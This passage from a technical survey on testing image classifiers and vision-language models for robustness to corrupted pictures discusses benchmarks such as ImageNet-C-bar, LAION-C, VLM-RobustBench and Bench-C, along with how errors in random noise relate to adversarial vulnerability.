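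They next built a test called ImageNet-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, and several unusual kinds of noise. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection before looking at the results of any special training method. These are the error rates of ResNet-50 networks, in per cent:

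| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Accuracy lost (points) | Gain over ordinary training on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
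| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 7.3 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds square patches of noise to the training pictures, is level with AugMix on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions it is four points worse and barely better than ordinary training. DeepAugment combined with AugMix, the leader of the old ImageNet-C leaderboard, keeps a little over half of its 17-point advantage. (ANT and the two DeepAugment networks came ready-trained with other settings, so comparisons with the ordinary network are less exact for them.)

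ImageNet-C-bar does not seem to be harder than ImageNet-C in general. Of five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation, three did better on ImageNet-C-bar, one did about the same and one was 1.1 points worse. This supports the explanation that the other networks had benefited from the similarity between their training augmentations and ImageNet-C's corruptions.

The distance measure has flaws, though. It puts one of the new noise types far from impulse noise, although Mintun and colleagues consider the two conceptually similar. It also doesn't explain the loss for Stylized-ImageNet, which trains on painting-like pictures that resemble none of the corruptions. The choice of corruptions also strongly affects the results. Without that noise type and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training.

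A tester can look for the problem by comparing the gains on individual corruptions. If a method trained with noise gains 20 points on the noise types and nothing elsewhere, the average overstates its general robustness. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the corruptions into two dissimilar sets, one for development and one for the final test. ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions are too similar to the 15 in the test to serve this purpose.

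### Models trained on pictures from the web

With a chosen augmentation method, a tester can at least list the operations. Overlap that comes from web pictures is harder to spot. High accuracy that hardly falls with severity is a warning sign, especially if many models have similar scores. Li and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet-C. Their own test, LAION-C, has six distortions at five levels:

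| Distortion | What happens to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | other pictures of similar colour replace its tiles |
| Glitched | strips move sideways and the colours separate |
| Vertical lines | short bent lines in the local colours replace the picture |
| Geometric shapes | 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other shapes cover it |
| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs cover it |
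| Luminance checkerboard | the squares of a grid become alternately lighter and darker |

Models and people chose one of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair. People can't reliably remember ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so using fewer makes the comparison fairer. Each class has 273 photographs, which gives about 131,000 distorted pictures in total. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general models that are now outdated.

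The LAION-C paper uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from the web collection LAION to check that its distortions are unusual. A network turns every picture in two collections into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the averages and spread of the two sets of lists. The FID was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so LAION-C is less like typical web pictures.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because FID compares whole collections. Mintun and colleagues found that a small share of similar training pictures can be enough to raise a score, and a collection of hundreds of millions could contain thousands of photo mosaics without much effect on FID. LAION-C has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on its pictures. A better check would search the training data for the nearest match to each distortion, which is possible only if the developer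 has published the data.

Nineteen people took part in the laboratory experiment. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent (guessing would give about 6%):

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
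| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people. This is right for the overall average, but the models' lead comes mostly from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On mosaics, the best person beat every model in the table.

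The comparison also favours the models somewhat. Each participant apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six people, while the best model is the best of 58. The time limit may also have held people back. But EVA-G beats the best person on shapes by 40 points, which is too large a gap for these reasons alone to explain.

The models may have succeeded in a different way from people. At the strongest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object, so Li and colleagues suspect that some models used the background that was still visible. A model that recognises a boat from a strip of sea may fail on a boat in a car park.

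Low scores raise the opposite question, whether the distortions leave enough information for anyone to answer. Li and colleagues tested this by training one large vision model on more than 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose on all of them:

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 51.2% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
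| After training | 80.6% | 93.6% | 96.8% | 97.8% | 89.8% | 67.4% |

The distorted pictures therefore contain much more usable information than the model first used. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a network can learn clues people would never notice, so the experiment doesn't establish that people can still recognise the objects. Even after training, accuracy on the strongest mosaics was only 47.7%. The experiment also shows how quickly training on the test would destroy its value, and Li and colleagues ask developers to train on it only for analysis.

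One objection to LAION-C is that its scores may be of little use to someone who wants to deploy a model, because no camera produces a luminance checkerboard. Li and colleagues accept that the distortions are artificial, but argue that web collections probably contain every realistic corruption, so only artificial ones can test how a model handles something new.

The objection is strong if the tester knows what damage to expect. If a camera will face blur and compression, ImageNet-C is the more relevant test, and it hardly matters whether the model copes because its web training data included such images or because it has some more general ability. LAION-C is more useful for testing how a model handles unexpected inputs. However, Li and colleagues don't test whether success on LAION-C's mosaics and checkerboards predicts success on unexpected inputs in real use, so this remains an assumption.

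The two tests also rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank agreement (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so the tests put about five out of six pairs of models in the same order. A tester who has both scores should look most closely at the models whose ranks differ between the two.

### From artificial damage to natural change

A deployed model is also given new photographs with different objects, backgrounds and lighting. Taori and colleagues call these differences "natural", and they call damage added to existing photographs "synthetic". They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to test whether models that are robust to one are also robust to the other.

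More accurate models usually do better on new photographs as well, so Taori and colleagues first estimated how much of a score this explains. They fitted a curve, β, to 78 models with ordinary training. It predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard test. The effective robustness of a model *f* is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

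Suppose ordinary models that get 76% on the standard test get 64% on new photographs, and those that get 80% get 68%. A model that gets 76% and 66% has an effective robustness of 2 points. Another that gets 80% and 67% has an effective robustness of −1 point, although it is more accurate on both sets.

An altered model with a high value can still be less accurate than its original, so Taori and colleagues also compare the two. On one video test, ResNet-50 networks with adversarial training, which alters inputs during training to fool the network, were on average 4.3 points above the prediction. But they were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, because adversarial training had lowered their overall accuracy.

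They then calculated how closely robustness to corruptions went with effective robustness on four natural test sets, leaving out the ordinary models:

| Natural test set | Contents | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs collected much like the originals | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | objects in a variety of scenes | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | frames from videos | 0.61 |
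| YTBB-Robust | frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to synthetic changes often transfers little or not at all to natural changes, which fits the first two rows. A correlation of 0.24 means corruption robustness accounts for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues leave the more encouraging video results to future research.

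Similarity is a plausible explanation, because video frames often have motion blur and compression damage, while ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs chosen in a slightly different way. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG damage raised its accuracy on the YouTube frames by 6.3 points, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. But training on black-and-white pictures also raised it by 1.8 points, which is harder to explain by similarity. None of these methods helped consistently across the natural test sets.

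Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several kinds of natural change, and it didn't help reliably. The best model trained this way reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in the same year. They introduced ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes, and found that DeepAugment, which uses artificial distortions, improved accuracy on it. Taori and colleagues confirmed this in their own analysis, where DeepAugment with AugMix exceeded the predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R by 11.2 points. Djolonga and colleagues tested 40 models on the same natural datasets as Taori and colleagues and broadly agreed with them.

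Mintun and colleagues suggest how both findings could be true. Training on artificial changes may help with natural changes that look similar but do little for the rest, and the two groups used different artificial changes. Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation on natural pictures, but it agrees with the results on video. It also suggests that a better way to choose corruptions is to start from damaged pictures collected in use and look for artificial operations that resemble them.

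Later work has complicated the advice to train on more data. Li and colleagues cite 2023 and 2024 research by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that tests that change an image's style, such as from photographs to drawings, overlap with the web dataset LAION-400M. A model trained on web data may therefore do well on drawings because it has seen many of them. Models can become familiar with natural test sets in this way, just as they can with blur and noise.

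The speech and video tests also suggest that results from artificial conditions transfer partly to real ones. The simulated office was a good guide to average error rates in the measured office, but two video models swapped ranks between the artificial and real driving conditions of *GRAPE-Bench*.

The most direct check is to collect and label pictures from the place where the model will work, then see whether the model with the better corruption score is also more accurate on them. A thousand pictures can be enough to compare two models. If exactly one of the two models is right on 100 of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about one percentage point, so a gap of three points would probably be real.

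## Testing models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. A tester can damage the picture and count the wrong answers, as with a classifier, but the wording of the question and the answer options also give the model information. For example, a model can answer "What colour is a ripe banana?" without using the picture. Its accuracy on such questions will stay high however badly the tester damages the picture, and the tester can easily mistake this for robustness.

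### Does the model need the picture?

The basic control is to ask the same questions without the picture. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the visual gain (VG), and express the harm from a corruption as a share of it, the Relative Corruption Error (RCE):

$$\mathrm{VG}=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{no picture}},\qquad \mathrm{RCE}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{VG}}\times 100\%$$

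Suppose a model answers 88% of questions correctly with clean pictures, 80% with blurred ones and 40% with none. Clean pictures raise its accuracy by 48 points and blurring removes 8 of them, so the RCE is 17%. If the model could answer 72% without pictures, the same 8 points would be half of the gain, and the RCE would be 50%. An RCE of 100% means that the damaged pictures are no more useful than no pictures.

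A model that can't use the picture at all will still get, on average, 25% of four-option questions and 10% of ten-option questions right by guessing. The options can also reveal the answer. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a five-option task with a fixed layout. Shuffling the options for each question removes clues based on their position. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish test, adds a control that keeps the picture and the options but removes the question.

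Training on similar questions can teach a model such shortcuts. When *SurgCheck* (2026) removed the images from a test of a model trained to answer questions about surgery, the model's score on questions about the surgeon's action fell only from 79.4 to 72.6. On reworded questions with fewer hints, it scored 29.7 even with the images. A corruption test on the original questions would have made this model look very robust. Questions that need the image are a better starting point. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), for example, models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

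As a control, a tester can remove the picture or replace it with a blank one. A blank picture keeps the input format the same, but the model may reply that it sees only black. If the picture is removed, the model may refuse to answer. Either control works if the tester reports which one was used and counts refusals and empty replies separately.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions, with and without the accompanying images. GPT-5.5 returned empty replies to 79% of the questions without images and 38% with them, possibly because replies were limited to 128 tokens. For 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. That figure overstates what any single model can do, since it counts a lucky guess by any of the five.

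### Spatial damage in VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 openly available models with 4 to 30 billion parameters: five versions of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL3.5, two of Molmo2, and Gemma 3 12B. They applied 42 corruptions at three severities and seven changes with no severity levels, such as mirroring, for a total of 133 versions of each picture. The questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions in 30 subjects with ten options each.

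The main comparison covers the nine models that answer directly, without reasoning first. On average, they answered 88% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures and about 41% without pictures. On MMMU-Pro, the figures were 36% and 24%. MMBench is therefore the more informative of the two for a corruption test. These are average losses on MMBench for two of the families, in percentage points:

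| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low | medium | high | InternVL3.5: low | medium | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging ("upsample") | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Solarising | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
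| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Heavy JPEG compression hardly affected the nine models' scores, but the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered them by an average of 8.1 points. Saxena and colleagues conclude that changes to a picture's spatial structure, including resampling, do far more harm than their appearance suggests. They suspect the cause is how these models cut a picture into small patches. Warping and frosted glass disturb the structure inside a patch, while compression and brightness changes mostly preserve it.

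The settings may explain part of the finding. For frosted glass, the only listed setting that changes with severity is the strength of the blur. If the code swaps pixels equally far at every level, a stronger blur smooths out the jagged edges that the swapping leaves, so "low" is the harshest version. That would explain why the losses shrink as severity rises. Solarising inverts every value above a threshold, so a white page turns black even at the mildest setting. Nobody rated how damaged the pictures looked, and "low" for one corruption may be harsher than "high" for another.

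Enlarging the pictures caused the largest losses, but these are also the hardest to interpret. Making a picture six times wider and taller loses no information. If the code then crops it back to its original size, only one thirty-sixth of the picture remains, and many questions become unanswerable. Saxena and colleagues don't say whether they crop. All 11 models, despite their different designs, lost between 26 and 34 points, which fits missing content better than subtle resampling errors. The results for warping and frosted glass are better evidence of spatial fragility.

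Among the on-off changes, flipping pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by an average of 10.3 points, inverting the colours by 10.1 and mirroring by 6.9. But mirroring a picture changes the correct answer to "Which animal is on the left?", and inverting the colours changes the answer to "What colour is the car?". The test keeps the original answers, so it marks some correct replies as errors, as the video test with reversed clips did.

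The results on MMMU-Pro are much less precise. The paper reports using 532 questions, but the published accuracies fit 324. On that count, Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of 23 questions and lost 24 under the strongest warping, so a single question put its RCE above 100%. Saxena and colleagues call this corruption "truly adversarial", although nobody searched for an input that would fool the model.

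The same model scored higher on 74% of the 133 corrupted versions than on the clean pictures, but the average gain was only about half a point, or fewer than two questions. Every version is compared with the same clean run, so one or two unlucky answers in that run can make most corruptions look helpful.

Model size did not predict robustness well. Under heavy shot noise, the Qwen3-VL models lost 5.1 points and Gemma 3 lost 12.9. Reasoning before answering did not make models more robust either. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on MMMU-Pro with clean images, compared with 35.2% for the version that answers directly, but its worst loss was 23.1 points, compared with 9.0. The reasoning version probably makes more use of the image, so corrupting the image lowers its accuracy more.

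### When the answer survives but the confidence doesn't

Accuracy depends only on which option a model ranks first. A model whose confidence in the right answer falls from 95% to 40% still gets full marks if that answer ranks first, though a little more damage to the image might change its answer. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a test called Bench-C and a score based on the probabilities of all the options.

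Let $p_1,\dots,p_K$ be the probabilities that the model gives to *K* options. The score combines two measures:

$$S=\frac{-\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log K},\qquad C=\big|\mathbf{1}(\text{answer correct})-\max_k p_k\big|$$

*S* measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. *C* is the calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and whether it was right. A correct answer at 90% confidence has an error of 0.1, and a wrong answer at 90% has an error of 0.9. If Δ stands for the value on the damaged picture minus the value on the clean one, the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) is

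$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a smaller calibration error. The second is an extra penalty for a model whose error grows while it becomes more certain. The third reduces the reward when the error shrinks but the model becomes less certain. Scores run from −2 to 1, and higher is better.

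An invented test of ten questions shows how accuracy can rise while the score falls. To keep it simple, suppose the model spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the other options:

| Answer, clean → damaged | Questions | Confidence, clean → damaged | *C*, clean → damaged | RAS per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 5 | 90% → 60% | 0.1 → 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 90% → 70% | 0.1 → 0.7 | −0.6 |
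| Wrong → right | 2 | 70% → 70% | 0.7 → 0.3 | +0.4 |
| Wrong → wrong | 2 | 60% → 60% | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0 |

The damage raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, because two wrong answers become right and only one right answer becomes wrong. But the average RAS is −0.13, mainly because the model's confidence is much lower on the five answers it still gets right.

Corrupting an image can turn a model's wrong answer into a right one by luck. If the model abandons a wrong answer to a four-option question and picks another at random, it has a one-in-three chance of being right. Sui and colleagues find that heavier corruption raises the average score on questions the model first got wrong, but lowers the score by more on questions it first got right. They interpret the improvement as instability rather than better vision. In VLM-RobustBench, slight darkening and faint Gaussian noise raised average accuracy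 on MMBench by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

### What Bench-C found

Bench-C has 849 multiple-choice questions and applies 19 corruptions at five severities, which makes 80,655 damaged versions. The corruptions are the 15 from ImageNet-C and its four extras. The 13 models in the main comparison are all openly available: Emu3-Chat, Monkey-Chat, Gemma 3, Falcon2-VLM, Eagle-X5, mPLUG-Owl3, Idefics3, Molmo, SAIL-VL 1.6, DeepSeek-VL2-Small, Phi-4-Multimodal, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. These are some of the results:

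| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 66.7 | 55.2 | −0.118 |
| Kimi-VL 16B | 63.0 | 53.4 | −0.098 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 7B | 46.5 | 41.6 | −0.049 |
| Falcon2-VLM 11B | 44.1 | 40.0 | −0.058 |
| Emu3-Chat 8B | 35.2 | 31.1 | −0.057 |

Qwen2.5-VL has the worst RAS of all 13 models but also the highest accuracy on damaged pictures. Like other scores based on how much accuracy a model loses, RAS favours models whose accuracy was low to begin with. Qwen2.5-VL is still a better choice than Emu3 for a company that needs correct answers.

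The pooled results make it possible to work out how much of the score comes from hidden changes in confidence:

| Answer, clean → damaged | Share of cases | Average RAS | Contribution to the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 39.9% | −0.019 | −0.008 |
| Right → wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 | −0.085 |
| Wrong → right | 4.8% | +0.462 | +0.022 |
| Wrong → wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 | −0.009 |

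Answers that stay correct account for only about a tenth of the overall score of −0.080. Most of the score comes from answers that changed, which accuracy already counts. Confidence in the answers that stay correct does fall, which accuracy doesn't measure, but the average drop is small.

The RAS can also be positive when a right answer turns wrong. In that case, the calibration error changes by *p* + *p*′ − 1, where *p* and *p*′ are the model's confidence before and after. If the model was right with 45% confidence and is now wrong with 40% confidence, the error falls by 0.15 and the RAS is positive. Most failures in the published data lower the score because the models were usually confident, but a model with low confidence can get a score that is too high.

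At the other extreme, RAS is redundant for a model that is always certain. *C* is then 0 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one, so the average RAS equals the change in accuracy. Real models can come close to this. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) found that a Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to 4 bits per parameter had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions but answered only 55.6% of them correctly. Some of this certainty may come from measuring confidence on very short answers. Testers should therefore check the clean confidence values before relying on RAS.

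### Whether the choice of questions biases the result

To choose the questions, Sui and colleagues started from six existing tests and drew about 4,000 candidates. Three small models, MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B, answered each question at all severities of each corruption. If π*ₖ* is the share of severities at which a model chose option *k*, its inconsistency is

$$G=\frac{1-\sum_k\pi_k^2}{1-1/K}$$

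A model that answers B, B, B, C, C across five severities on a four-option question gets an inconsistency score of (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/0.75, or 0.64, while a model that always answers B scores 0. Sui and colleagues averaged the scores for each question over models and corruptions, dropped every question that scored zero, and favoured questions that drew inconsistent answers and differed from those already chosen.

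This selection exaggerates how often corruption causes errors in ordinary use, and Sui and colleagues say the test doesn't estimate that frequency. Selecting questions this way can also change how models rank. Suppose model A loses 30 points on the sensitive fifth of all questions and 2 on the rest, while model B loses 25 and 4. Over all questions, A loses 7.6 points and B loses 8.2, but B loses fewer points on a test made only of the sensitive questions.

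The small models may also answer inconsistently because they are guessing. The method would then select questions that are too hard for them rather than questions where damage hides a needed detail. The 13 larger models also answered the chosen questions inconsistently, which is evidence that the selection isn't specific to the three small models. Running the same models on a random sample of the 4,000 candidate questions would show how much the selection changes the losses and the ranking.

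At least none of the three models used to select questions is among the 13 tested, so no model is tested on questions chosen for its own successes or failures. Erol's blur test shows why this matters. It used 100 questions that the compressed Qwen model and SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model, had both answered correctly. Blur lowered both from 100% to 97%. The uncompressed Qwen model stayed at 97%, which Erol reads as a tentative sign that compression makes a model more sensitive to blur. But the compressed model started at 100% only because of how the questions were selected, so it could lose correct answers under blur but not gain any. The uncompressed model could do both, and the two Qwen models had the same score with blur.

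### Repeated sampling for closed models

Companies often don't reveal the probabilities behind a model's answers. A tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times with random sampling on and counting how often each option comes up. Ten repeats can be too few, because a model that gives one option a 90% probability will choose it all ten times in about 35% of cases, and so look completely certain. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also changes the frequencies, so it must stay the same for clean and damaged pictures.

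Sui and colleagues checked the method on Qwen3-VL-Plus, using 100 questions and one corruption. The RAS was −0.036 when estimated by sampling and −0.037 when calculated from the model's actual probabilities. Across all 19 corruptions, Qwen3-VL-Plus lost 8.4 points and GPT-4o lost 7.6. With 100 questions, this difference is too small to rank the two models.

### Where the damage enters the model

A typical vision-language model has an encoder that turns the picture into numbers, a projection that converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to name the object from the numbers at each stage. They then added four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and snow to photographs from the Pascal VOC collection. These are the accuracies before and after, in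 per cent:

| Model | Probe on encoder | Probe on projection | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 38.0 → 38.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 |

BLIP-2's answers seem unaffected by image corruption, although its encoder loses information. The model already fails to turn most of what the encoder captures from clean pictures into correct answers, so losing a little of it makes no difference. In LLaVA-NeXT, which answers well on clean pictures, most of the loss occurs in the encoder, and the language model restores little of it. A probe trained on clean pictures may overstate these losses, because corruption can shift the encoder's outputs without removing the information.

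Chandhok and colleagues also cut pictures into pieces and shuffled them, which lowered LLaVA-NeXT's score at naming objects by only 2.3 points, while reducing the pictures to outlines lowered it by 15.1. This is consistent with the idea that distortion inside a patch does more harm than moving whole patches, at least for object recognition. Shuffling would presumably lower scores much more on questions about where things are.

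### Coverage of frontier models

These experiments mostly use small or old models. *BRUCE* (2026) comes closest to comparing frontier models, testing GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on science questions with damaged images. It finds that GPT-4.1 is capable but relies heavily on having the complete image, and that two open models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, are the most robust.

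Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on one set of multiple-choice chemistry questions even with clean images. *BRUCE* attributes this to difficulty, but random guessing should get some of them right, so a problem with the answer format is more likely. A model that starts at zero can't lose accuracy, so that set can't measure its robustness. Li and colleagues used LAION-C to test GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are even older models. None of these tests covers the flagship models of autumn 2026.

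## What errors in random noise imply about attacks

Accuracy on random damage and resistance to attack can differ widely, but Ford and colleagues argue that they are closely linked when the damage is Gaussian noise. A network that makes even a few errors in random noise probably also mislabels some picture that looks almost identical to the clean one. The error rate in noise gives a good estimate of how close the two pictures are.

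### The distance to a flat boundary

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. A boundary in this space separates the pictures that the network labels "bicycle" from the rest. Suppose the boundary is flat and the clean picture lies on the correct side, at distance *d* from it.

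Gaussian noise moves the picture a little in every dimension, but only movement towards the wall can cause an error. However many dimensions there are, that movement is a single random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let *Z* be a random number from the standard bell curve and Φ(*t*) the probability that *Z* is below *t*. The error rate μ is then

$$\mu=\mathbb{P}(\sigma Z>d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

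For error rates below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so the distance comes out positive.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√3072, or 5.54, which is 24 times as long. It typically changes each colour value by about 25 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, while a change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the picture would change each value by about one step.

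The gap comes from the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, less than the distance to the decision boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't bring the input closer to it, whereas an attacker can move the input straight towards it.

Making a network much more reliable in noise moves a flat boundary surprisingly little:

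| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. This helps explain how the ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues tested could be nearly perfect in faint noise and score zero under attack. Ford and colleagues calculate that on ImageNet, even at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5.0 away. A change of that length is still almost invisible in pictures of this size.

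Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had already worked out this geometry in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). They proved that, when the decision boundary is flat or only slightly curved, noise in a random direction must be roughly √*n* times as long as the smallest adversarial change to alter the label, where *n* is the number of dimensions. They also showed that an attacker who can search only within *m* random directions needs a change about √(*n*/*m*) times as long as the smallest one, so searching 1% of the directions makes it only about ten times as long.

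Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four networks with 1,000 pictures each. The average length needed was within 10% of the prediction, whether the search covered all directions or only one in a hundred. They did not test smaller fractions, and the proof requires a flatter boundary as *m* gets smaller, so the result is weaker evidence about purely random noise.

### How closely real networks fit

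Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest mislabelled picture with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the picture in the direction that most increases the network's error. If the boundary were flat, the distance from the test picture to the nearest mislabelled one would be 2.33 times the noise level.

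Most results were close to this line. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The published chart shows medians for groups of 50 pictures, so individual pictures may fit less well. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

The paper gives enough detail on three individual pictures to check the formula:

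| Picture | Noise level σ | Error rate in noise | Predicted distance | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 0.05 | about 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, mislabelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet panda, mislabelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

(For the "frog" error, Ford and colleagues print a prediction of 0.081. This would fit an error rate of 2.1%, so one of the two figures is probably a slip.)

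The predictions are about the right size. For the panda, an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error only 0.024 away, a tenth of the distance predicted for "miniature poodle". This is consistent with the formula, because each wrong label has its own boundary and error rate. A tester who counts only one kind of error in noise can therefore badly underestimate what an attacker could do.

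A network for MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, broke the pattern. Madry and colleagues had trained it adversarially, and it resisted small changes to each pixel, but it did worse than an ordinary network in most kinds of noise:

| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Random black pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
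| Noise limited to 100 common patterns | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random bending of the digit | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The network seems to have learnt to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes any small change, even one an attacker has chosen carefully. But if the cut-off is halfway between black and white, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 turns about 5% of black pixels white. The resulting decision boundary is far from flat, so low accuracy in noise no longer implies that a small change will fool the network. Rounding suits MNIST because its digits are almost pure black and white, but it would destroy much of the information in a photograph.

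### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

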